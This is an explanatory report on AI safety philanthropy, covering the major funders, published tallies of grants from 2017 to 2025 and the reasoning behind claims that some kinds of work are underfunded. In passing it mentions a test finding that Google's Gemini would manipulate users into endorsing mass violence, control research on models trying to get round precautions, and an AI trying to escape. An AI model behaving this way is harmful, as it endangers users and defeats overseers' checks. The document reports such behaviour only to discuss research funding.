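# Independent Analyses of Gaps in AI Safety Philanthropy

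## What a funding gap analysis is and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving to work that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. The money goes to university groups, non-profit laboratories, think tanks, campaigners and training programmes. A small number of funders supply most of it, and some of them publish the recipient, amount and date of each grant. Since 2017, several outsiders have compiled tallies, which add up these grants by funder, year or kind of work. A funding gap analysis combines a tally with a gap claim, which is an argument from the tally that some kind of work should receive more money.

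### What the money buys

Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to detect when they do not. Redwood Research, a non-profit, works on precautions that stay effective even if a model tries to get round them. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to donors from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, lists this among the work that the funder's grants have supported. Coefficient Giving was then called Open Philanthropy.

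Evaluations, including benchmarks, test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Open Philanthropy paid for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Percy Liang at Stanford University that testers now run on leading models before release. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended $500,000 for the non-profit FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for the EU's AI Office. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

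Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, mostly without experiments on current models. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history compiled from 323 dated events, dates the start of agent foundations to 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned from public outreach to formal problems such as decision theory and logical induction, the study of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

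Policy research is the study of which rules for AI would be good. With Open Philanthropy's support, the think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security studied how chips might enforce limits on their own use, and how developers can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Policy advocacy is the work of getting rules adopted, by drafting bills, briefing officials or persuading the public. Jason Green-Lowe wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP* that the mission of his organisation, the Center for AI Policy, was to convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) non-profit, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely.

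Field-building covers training, fellowships, events and other support meant to bring more people into this work. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact had trained more than 4,500 people through its online courses by late 2025.

Many grants fit none of these neatly, because funders often give general support, which goes to an organisation as a whole.

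### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, which Coefficient Giving (2025) linked to a plan to serve more donors. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd estimates that more than half of the field's philanthropic funding comes from this one source, so a tally of the whole field largely reflects one foundation's choices.

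The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019. Its money has come mainly from Jaan Tallinn. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put his fortune at about $900 million. SFF has outside evaluators rank the applications, and the funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals, from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. By McAleese's count, its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. *Closing the LTFF* gives the managers' reasons, including that they thought other work was more valuable and that unusual grants caused legal trouble for their host charity. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund of similar scope. The FTX Future Fund operated from February to November 2022, when the cryptocurrency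 exchange behind it went bankrupt and many recipients had to return their latest grants.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. It also runs private funds for people giving more than $100,000. It sends reports on those funds to donors but does not publish them, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to act fast. Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang* identifies Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, as the fund's manager and dates the fund to September 2023. The fund claims to have made more than 150 grants, though its page on the grant platform Manifund, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, shows money going to 46 projects.

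Two other funders have become large only recently. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss non-profit with an interest in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expects the OpenAI Foundation to give about $250 million in 2026 and Macroscopic to give up to $100 million. As of 1 November 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

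Outsiders can estimate funding from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF fairly well, but funding from the other funders poorly or hardly at all. As the less open funders grow, a tally based on public records covers a smaller share of the field.

### From grant records to a gap claim

An analysis starts with collecting funding records. McAleese ran a script over the databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds. Manifund built its own database, which, according to *Announcing Trace*, also includes rough estimates, marked as such, for giving that funders do not report.

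Next the analyst decides what counts as AI safety. McAleese included work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as risks to human survival, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. A broader definition would bring in other funders and many more universities. He also had to account for regranting, in which one funder passes money to another before it reaches the people who do the work. About half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, so he subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting the same dollars twice.

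Each grant then needs a category, which is hard to choose. In April 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million in general support to Epoch, a group that publishes data on trends in AI. McAleese mentions Epoch among organisations doing non-technical work such as governance. The funder's own appeal lists it beside Cybench, under making AI's abilities and risks visible. Someone who called the work forecasting and used the scheme in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* would put it in the same family as agent foundations. All three choices are defensible, and $6.9 million is enough to change how well funded a small category appears.

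The next step is to add up the grants, and multi-year grants can distort the yearly totals. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. A tally by award date counts all of it in 2021, so it understates the money CHAI had to spend in the following years.

A funding total is hard to interpret without a comparison. Some analysts compare it with an earlier year's total. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares it with the number of papers in each research direction. Green-Lowe counted people, and in *An Activist View of AI Governance* he estimated that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate. Coefficient Giving used climate philanthropy, which totaled some $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, by its estimate about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

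Each of these standards rests on an assumption that the grant records cannot support. Comparing grants with papers assumes that grants should follow publications, but a research direction may have many papers because companies already pay for the work. Comparing AI with climate change assumes that a dollar buys similar progress on both. Nobody knows the right ratio of researchers to advocates, though three to one may well be wrong.

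The last step is the conclusion that the category is neglected, and it needs more than the tally.

### Shares and the next dollar

Suppose a tally puts G<sub>k</sub> dollars in category k and G dollars in all the categories together. Then

share of k = G<sub>k</sub> / G

Both numbers describe money already spent. A gap claim concerns marginal value, meaning the good that the next dollar would do in the category, as opposed to the average good of the dollars before it. That figure has to beat the funding bar, the expected value per dollar that a proposal must reach for a funder to accept it. Todd uses the term when he notes that Open Philanthropy had judged some organisations, including most of those in agent foundations, to be below its bar, and adds that the judgement might be mistaken. If V<sub>k</sub>(x) is the good that x dollars do in category k, and b is the bar, the claim that k should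 have more money amounts to

V<sub>k</sub>′(G<sub>k</sub>) > b

where V<sub>k</sub>′ is the slope of V<sub>k</sub>, the extra good per extra dollar at the present level of spending. The bar belongs in the formula because the money has an alternative use.

Here is an invented field with $100 million in grants and a funding bar of 5 units of good per dollar.

| Kind of work | Money so far | Share | Good from the next dollar |
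|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $60 million | 60% | 8 units |
| Field-building | $30 million | 30% | 3 units |
| Policy advocacy | $10 million | 10% | 4 units |

Advocacy has by far the smallest share, but the next dollar should sometimes still go to technical work, the largest category. Suppose the one capable advocacy group already has all the money it can use, and the only other applicant would repeat its work. Meanwhile, a technical team has a method that works but can't afford the engineers to extend it. The next dollar should then go to the technical team, and advocacy falls short of the bar, even if the first $10 million of advocacy did more good per dollar than anything else in the table. If a second strong advocacy group applied with a proposal worth 9 units per dollar, the best use of the next dollar would change without any change to the shares in the table.

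Shares are still of some use. Funders tend to pick the best proposals first, so returns usually fall as a category grows, and a small category may have good proposals left. Suppose that spending x on category k produces value V<sub>k</sub>(x) = a<sub>k</sub> log x, where a<sub>k</sub> measures how useful that kind of work is. The next dollar is then worth a<sub>k</sub> / x, and the money does the most good when each category's share is proportional to its a<sub>k</sub>. In the invented field, the three values of a<sub>k</sub> are in the ratio 480 : 90 : 40, so advocacy, the smallest category, should get about 7% of the money, but it gets 10%. We can tell that it gets too much only if we know the a<sub>k</sub>, which no grant database contains.

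Some gap claims do address the value of additional funding. Green-Lowe argues that the first study of a problem can be enormously useful if a million people are ready to act on it, but that the 200th study of AI risk adds little when only 60 advocates can use it. This is the right kind of argument because it gives a reason why the next dollar of research would achieve less than earlier ones did, but it doesn't show what the next dollar of advocacy would achieve.

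Funders' own accounts are also mixed. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, conceded that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back its spending in that area for a year or two. That suggests good proposals went unfunded. But he also said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. The staff shortage seems to have continued. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the organization closed an open call for proposals to free staff for finding founders.

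Coefficient Giving wants founders because most of the activities that would help AI safety have no serious project behind them. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes this mainly to a lack of promising applications. If that is right, a kind of work can be badly neglected and still gain little from more money alone, because it needs someone to run the project.

In other areas, money does seem to be the constraint. Good Ventures declines some grants for reasons other than their value, and some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This claim is about the value of the next dollar, which is what a funding gap analysis should estimate, but it comes from an appeal to donors that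 doesn't show how the multiple was calculated.

### What makes an analysis independent

For these tallies, an analysis is independent if the analyst neither chose the grants it examines nor answers to the people who did. This is a modest requirement that many people with a stake in the result can meet.

Green-Lowe is the clearest case. When he published *Please Donate to CAIP*, his organisation had 30 days to find money or close, and he said openly that the post was partly a fundraiser. In later posts he argues that the field has too few advocates, meaning too few organisations like his. Todd wrote in a personal capacity, but he had just served as a recommender for SFF, helping it choose among projects that another funder had rejected or might have rejected. Manifund publishes figures on the whole field and also asks donors, in *Regranting in 2026*, to fund its own AI safety grants.

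None of this makes a sum wrong, and anyone can repeat the addition where the records are public. The interest matters more where the analyst has to use judgement, in deciding what counts as AI safety and above all in choosing the standard of comparison. A reader might reasonably ask whether another equally natural standard would have produced the same gap.

Outsiders also lack information that funders have. Grant databases list the proposals that funders accepted, but the ones that just missed the bar, which would show what more money could fund, are in the funders' files. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what its catastrophic-risk team funds and why. He was defending his employer, but he was also in a position to know which proposals it had refused.

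## Counting the money by funder, 2017 to 2025

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), the first of these tallies, added up the budgets of groups explicitly trying to reduce the risk to human survival from a machine far more intelligent than people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes careful reasoning about how to do the most good, published it in February 2017, when the field was small enough for one person to go through organisation by organisation. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford did almost all of the work and spent $1.75 million between them. For 2016, Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with some programme on AI safety, spending perhaps $6.6 million.

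### Farquhar's count of budgets

Farquhar tried to count money in the year when people did the work, which is often later than the year of the award. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded a round of research grants in 2015. Farquhar assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. This method avoids the jumps that large multi-year awards cause in a tally by award date, but it requires guessing how fast universities spend. Farquhar warned that individual grants would not follow the schedule.

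He had even less information about companies, so he asked researchers how much of their time went to safety and multiplied the answer by $300,000 per person, including overheads and computing. His 2016 estimate of $1.6 million for industry therefore represents just over five full-time researchers.

He sorted the work by reading grant abstracts and organisations' websites. These are his estimates in millions of dollars, with 2017 as a forecast:

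| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not estimated |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

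Later writers usually quote the $9 million. Farquhar called the 2017 data a very loose guess, and his pie chart for that year totals $10.5 million. Most of the difference is $1 million that he assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning and had not yet published its finances. Growth from the $6.56 million for 2016 is 60% using the pie chart's total, compared with 39% in the table.

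*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* also contains some early claims about funding gaps. Farquhar thought that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field, and that this could leave too little guidance for policymakers on long-run strategy and too little communication between safety researchers and the rest of AI. In his figures, non-technical spending did lag between 2014 and 2016, growing by a factor of 2.4 while technical spending grew almost fivefold. But the whole gap in growth came from 2015. Both roughly doubled in 2016, and he forecast that non-technical spending would grow faster than technical spending in 2017. He writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows a 61% rise, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million.

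Including company spending also skews the comparison toward technical work. Farquhar pointed out that a researcher who moved from a poorly paid non-profit job to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much without necessarily doing ten times as much good. Several researchers had made similar moves. Excluding companies lowers the technical share for 2016 from 71% to 62%.

He attributed the gaps mainly to problems that more money alone would not have fixed. Nobody quite knew how to train a strategy researcher, so he suggested a master's or PhD course. He thought outreach was scarce because organisations feared that a clumsy message would frame the issue badly.

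FLI funded the research project behind the tally, and its grants also supplied most of the money for academic technical work. That connection matters less because Farquhar sorted spending by the organisation doing the work. For example, he listed a strategy centre under the Future of Humanity Institute even though Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through FLI. This sensibly avoids double counting, but it means the tally has no figure for any funder.

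### McAleese's count of grants

Stephen McAleese started from the funders instead in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he wrote in July 2023 and updated until January 2025, mainly to help people who needed funding find it. He used the databases of funders that were still operating and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's database. He counted that fund's grants only up to 1 August 2022, because recipients had to return many of the later ones.

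McAleese's definition covers research on risks from advanced AI, but his totals also include general support for whole organisations, $490,000 for a programme called ML Safety Scholars and $250,000 for a Campaign for Responsible AI. One reader objected that "AI safety" should cover only research and the activities that support it, and that activism and policy work belonged under a wider heading such as risk mitigation. McAleese's totals would be smaller under that definition, though nobody has worked out by how much.

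His correction for regranting counted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF in the LTFF's total. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, nearly half of the $6.67 million the LTFF granted that year for all causes. About two thirds of the LTFF's grants went to AI safety, so the correction moved roughly $2 million of AI safety money from Open Philanthropy's total to the LTFF's. The field's total is still right, but Open Philanthropy's share is slightly too low.

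The results for the main funders are below. The 2022 figures come from the July 2023 edition of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the rest come from the update.

| Funder | Running total | Median grant | Mean grant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336m | $257,000 | $1.67m | $73m | $46m | $63.6m |
| SFF | $53m | $100,000 | $274,000 | $7m | $30m | $13.2m |
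| LTFF | $10m | $25,000 | not given | $5m | $4.3m | $4m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | not given | not given | $32m | none | none |

The running totals seem to stop at the end of 2023, although McAleese updated his chart with data for 2024. Open Philanthropy's total rose by only $29 million between the two editions, less than half of what he counted for 2024 alone. Including 2024 would bring it to about $400 million. If the LTFF gave $5 million in 2022 and $4.3 million in 2023, its $10 million total leaves almost nothing for its first five years, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

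Dividing each funder's total by its mean grant gives about 200 AI safety grants for Open Philanthropy and a similar number for SFF. Open Philanthropy gave six times as much money because its grants were larger. A few were very large, so its mean grant is more than six times its median. Any breakdown by kind of work is therefore fragile, since reclassifying one large grant can change it more than reclassifying dozens of ordinary ones.

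SFF's median grant fell from $216,000 in the first edition to $100,000 in the second. SFF may have started making smaller grants. But in the update, McAleese also counted Lightspeed Grants, a new fund that also drew mainly on Jaan Tallinn's money, as part of SFF. If Lightspeed's grants were smaller, adding them would have lowered the median even if SFF's own grants had not changed.

### Companies and universities

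Grant databases leave out researchers whose employers pay for safety work directly. McAleese estimated this for four companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a start-up founded in 2022. He asked what their safety teams would cost if they were non-profits:

contribution = team size × salary × 2

The factor of two allows for payroll taxes, offices, computing and other costs. McAleese chose it as a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

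For Anthropic he guessed a team of 10 to 40 people and a median salary of $360,000. Doubling the salary gives $720,000 per person, but he entered $600,000 and did not explain why. The contribution is then

10 × $600,000 = $6 million at the low end

40 × $600,000 = $24 million at the high end

His published range for Anthropic is $6.2 million to $32 million. It differs from these products because he used Guesstimate, an online tool that draws random values for each uncertain input and shows the spread of the results. His high end is well above $24 million, presumably because he also treated the cost per person as uncertain.

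McAleese estimated that the four companies together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The midpoints of his team sizes give almost the same total, $30.5 million, made up of $15 million for Anthropic, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $5 million for DeepMind and $3 million for Conjecture. The range is too narrow. The four low ends add up to $12 million and the high ends to $73 million. The tool's range is tighter because, in its calculation, a guess that is too low for one company is often offset by a guess that is too high for another. McAleese himself suspected that his estimates were off in the same direction for all four, since companies probably spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

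The $32 million is still a figure for 2023, even in the January 2025 edition. In that update, McAleese raised Anthropic's venture funding from $1.5 billion to over $7 billion but left its staff at 164 and its safety team at 10 to 40. Much of the apparent twentyfold growth in company spending since Farquhar's estimate of $1.6 million for 2016 comes from a higher assumed cost per person. McAleese's midpoints come to about 60 researchers, who would cost $18 million at Farquhar's $300,000 each.

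McAleese's academic estimate is much less precise, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower bound counts only academics connected with effective altruism, the movement from which most of the field's funders come, while the upper bound includes contributions from other academics. Better accounting wouldn't close much of this gap, because the disagreement is over which work to count. Universities do a great deal of research on topics such as robustness and transparency in machine learning. Gavin Leech had argued that this work, even after a steep discount for being only loosely related to AI safety, adds up to about as much as effective altruists contribute. McAleese chose to count only research aimed at AI safety that the usual funders weren't already paying for. He believed they funded most of the academic groups he had listed, so he settled on about $1 million a year.

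He then added $10 million for 2023 from a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's funder of basic research, bringing the total to $11 million. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so the government figure includes some philanthropic money.

### The readers' table and the count for 2024

One reader found the overview valuable but confusing and commented with a table of expected funding for 2024. It included $80 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from FLI, $30 million from AI companies, $20 million from Tallinn and $20 million from the British government's new AI taskforce. The reader first gave the total as $169 million, then corrected it to $189 million after another reader added up the lines.

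McAleese later posted his own count of what funders gave in 2024 in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. It came to $111.2 million. Much of the difference from the reader's forecast is because he left out the taskforce and the companies' own safety teams. But the forecast was also too high for funders included in both figures. The reader had expected a total of $132 million from Open Philanthropy, FLI, Tallinn and the LTFF, and McAleese found about $86 million.

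FLI accounts for more than half of that shortfall. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million on paper. The reader arrived at the $30 million by supposing that FLI could sell the donation for $300 million and spend the proceeds over ten years. Another commenter doubted that FLI would spend nearly that much in 2024. McAleese estimated its grants for the year at $5 million, based only on announced programmes.

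He also left out of his chart the $665 million gift, which was nearly twice as large as everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2023. This was reasonable, because FLI had not yet used most of it to fund work. But the chart includes a smaller cryptocurrency gift to FLI, of $25 million, so he did not apply this rule consistently. Farquhar's method would have counted both gifts as FLI spent the money.

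McAleese also revised the chart's trend line after a reader questioned the calculation. The line is a moving average of the yearly totals, and he raised the weight on the latest year from 0.33 to 0.4. Under the usual formula, where the weight is 2 / (N + 1) for an average over N years, that shortened the average from about five years to four.

### Dependence on one funder

The overview's best-supported finding is that the field relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Among the four funders in the table above, Open Philanthropy gave 62% of the money in 2022, 57% in 2023 and 79% in 2024. Its share was 57% in McAleese's wider count for 2024, which also includes the NSF, grants from OpenAI and a fund set up by AI companies. Without these, the total falls to about $88 million and Open Philanthropy's share rises to 72%.

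These percentages vary a lot, partly because multi-year grants are counted in a single year, but all are above half. The 2023 share falls to 41% if we add McAleese's $32 million for company safety teams, but that money paid for the companies' own staff, and non-profits and independent researchers could not apply for it.

McAleese's omissions are a more serious worry. He left out Longview Philanthropy, which he considered a smaller funder that drew much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Leaving it out would distort a later count much more. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to a post by a Longview team member cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. SFF's 2025 total was about $34 million, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $29 million (86%) as going to AI. McAleese's finding of dependence therefore applies only to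 the years he covered.

### Evidence of a shortage

McAleese did not sort the grants by kind of work, so his totals cannot show which kinds were short of money. He also asked whether the field lacked money, and proposed testing this by asking whether it would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If talented people were plentiful, the money would be worth more, because someone could quickly use it to hire one.

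McAleese's evidence was mixed. The LTFF accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, and the Future Fund accepted about 4%. The 2023 summer programme at MATS took about 60 of 460 applicants, although it cost less than $1 million to run. McAleese inferred that applicants and money were available, but that experienced researchers who could mentor others or start a similar programme were scarce. He still concluded that the field was somewhat short of money, talent and leadership. Acceptance rates can't settle the question because they don't show whether the rejected proposals were good.

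Later in 2023, two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published observations on the funding landscape, which they described as quick impressions they had not checked systematically. As evidence of unmet demand, they noted that Lightspeed Grants had received about 600 applications requesting a total of roughly $150 million, when it had planned to give $5 million. The LTFF's managers reported a gap of $450,000 a month over the following six months. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had heard from grantmakers that their main constraint had recently shifted from a lack of good projects to a lack of money. The two contributors cautioned that they did not know how many of the rejected applications would have met a funder's standards, and that some of the new funds might only be passing on money that would have reached the field anyway.

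Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote in September 2023 that all of its AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant. She was then its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety.

The two contributors also thought McAleese was too pessimistic about the year. He had projected that the main funders would give about 30% less than in 2022, with Open Philanthropy giving $50 million. They counted about $36 million in Open Philanthropy grants through July and expected closer to $60 million by December. McAleese later put Open Philanthropy's total at $46 million and the main funders' combined giving at about $80 million, down 31% from about $117 million. Most of that drop was due to the disappearance of the Future Fund. If his count and theirs covered the same grants, Open Philanthropy awarded only about $10 million in the last five months of the year, which would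 fit Cotra's account of teams that lacked the staff to spend more.

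## The 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's technical grants

McAleese's totals combine every kind of AI safety work. In October 2024 Thomas Barnes, posting as 22tom on the discussion site LessWrong, broke down the technical grants of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, by type of research. His *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) was based on a few hours' work with the public grant database. He found that about two thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money that year had gone to evaluations, and that its funding for all other technical work was on course to be more than 80% lower than in 2022.

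### Sorting by title

Barnes downloaded the list of grants and kept those that Open Philanthropy had filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". He separated out the policy grants and gave each remaining grant a focus area, such as evaluations, field-building or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), or labelled it "Multiple" or "Other". He then merged these areas into five clusters: empirical research, theory, forecasting and evaluating, field-building, and other.

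This scheme counts everything under the heading that isn't policy as technical safety, a broader category than research on making AI systems behave as intended. A 2025 copy of the same Open Philanthropy list includes $500,000 for a leadership training programme and $3.6 million for research at MIT on the trends and impacts of AI. Neither grant is clearly policy, nor is it safety research in the usual sense, but anyone using Barnes's method would have to count each as either policy or technical safety.

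Barnes usually classified a grant by its title alone, and warned that there were definitely errors. Some titles are clear enough for this, such as Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, which describes a grant of $547,452 to test language models on web tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. General support grants are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records $2.18 million for an organisation that works on evaluations, interpretability and governance, so the grant could reasonably go in any of those three categories. It is nearly 8% of Barnes's total for 2024. Moving it would leave evaluations in first place, but could raise or lower the combined total for the other categories by a quarter.

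### The fall since 2022

Barnes found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024. Evaluations received 68% of it, or about $19 million. The other $9 million was for interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other approaches. Leaving out evaluations, his yearly figures are:

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
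| 2022 | $62,089,504 | |
| 2023 | $43,417,089 | −30.1% |
| 2024, projected | $10,808,390 | −75.1% |

The fall over the two years is

1 − 10,808,390 / 62,089,504 = 1 − 0.174 = 82.6%

which matches the figure in the post. The projection is almost exactly 12/10 of the $9 million already in the database, so Barnes seems to have assumed that November and December would bring grants at the same rate as the first ten months. That is a fragile assumption for a funder whose awards are few and large.

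Removing evaluations from every year also overstates the fall in total technical funding. Scaling up the full $28 million in the same way gives about $34 million for 2024. That is at least 46% below 2022, since the 2022 figure excludes any spending by Open Philanthropy on evaluations.

### Direct work and investment

Barnes then divided the technical money by how it was meant to help. He called a grant "direct" if it paid for research meant to improve safety today, and listed interpretability, robustness, value alignment, theory and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to). "Investment" covered grants meant to help later, by training people or by reducing uncertainty through forecasting and evaluations. Most of the money was investment, since evaluations alone received 68% of it. He concluded that very few of the technical grants were directly about making sure that systems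 are aligned, controllable or safely built.

He also worried, more cynically, that evaluations might give a very good understanding of how and when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them or leading anyone to act. He linked to an essay on whether developers would slow down even if they caught their own AI trying to escape.

Timing is a poor way to separate direct work from indirect work. Theory counts as direct, although a theorem about idealised agents may take decades to affect a real system, if it ever does, while a test can affect a decision about releasing a model within weeks. Asking who has to act next is more useful. A test makes nothing safer until someone responds to a bad result, nor does a training course until its graduates do research. But a new control method also needs a developer willing to pay for it and accept the inconvenience, so Barnes's worry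 about unwilling developers applies to much of the direct work as well.

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the post, and confirmed that many of the past year's technical grants had come from a call for proposals on evaluations. He accepted that evaluations don't create new ways of making AI safer, but argued that they can make people willing to use safeguards, particularly costly ones, by showing them what a model can do and how quickly models are improving. So he rejected the claims that evaluations would cause no action and that very few grants were directly aimed at safe systems.

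Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason before it made the grants. Its November 2023 call, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, starts with a disagreement among experts. Some expected language-model agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps, to outperform professionals at nearly all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks mostly asked self-contained questions or set simple tasks, so high scores did little to settle the disagreement. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough that a good result would worry a sceptic and a poor one would reassure someone who expected imminent catastrophe. Policymakers could then rely on the resulting agreement when they set safety requirements.

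Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, a follow-up call from early 2025, reports that the British and American government AI safety institutes ran Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But running a test does not mean anyone will act on the result. Much of the hope expressed in the call rests on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take some step, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model reaches a given level of capability. These commitments work only if tests can show that a model has reached that level.

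The funder doubted that existing tests could do this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so the benchmark would soon stop distinguishing between strong models. Cybench measures skills needed for a catastrophic cyberattack, but it doesn't test, for example, whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws in software. A low score on such a benchmark could be reassuring, but a high score was not strong evidence that the model could do serious harm. A developer who didn't want to pause could fairly point that out.

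FAR.AI's test of manipulation, which led Google to make its model less compliant, is a better example for Nadeau's side. But that test measured whether a model would go along with something harmful, and the 2023 call excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, along with tests of their alignment, values or ethics. It funded measurements of how competently an agent performs a task when it doesn't refuse. Barnes was right on this point and could have gone further, because the largest item in a technical safety budget paid for measuring what models can do, and the call ruled out projects on whether they behave as intended.

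*Thoughts on these $1M and $500K AI safety grants* had already objected in July 2024 that at least two of the benchmark grants went to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that better benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits outweighed it. If that judgement was wrong, some of the money in the evaluations category did harm, which is a more serious criticism than that it was indirect.

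### The later figures for 2024

Nadeau also called the $28 million figure a modest underestimate, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on Open Philanthropy's website. He advised against comparing it directly with the figures for 2022 and 2023.

The underestimate turned out to be large. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* put the year's commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) later gave $46 million, which the earlier figure may simply have rounded up. The letter has no separate figure for benchmarks, so the last row here reuses the $25 million:

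| Figures for 2024 | Total | Evaluations | Everything else | Evaluations' share | Everything else, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, October 2024 | $28m | $19m | $9m ($10.8m projected) | 68% | −83% |
| Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | $50m | $25m | $25m | 50% | −60% |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | $46m | $25m | $21m | 54% | −66% |

Evaluations are still the largest single item, but they account for about half the money instead of two thirds. Funding for everything else still falls, but the amount left is about twice what Barnes projected. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the starting year. Compared with 2023, it is between 42% and 52%.

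These corrected percentages are rough, because the 2022 figure comes from Barnes's own sorting and the later totals come from the funder. The $25 million covers only benchmarks for agents. If Open Philanthropy paid for other evaluations in 2024, perhaps through general support, evaluations had a higher share and the fall in other work was steeper. The later totals may also include some of the money that Open Philanthropy directed for donors other than Good Ventures, most of which the public database leaves out. If so, a count from the database alone would show a larger fall. Across all causes, those donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

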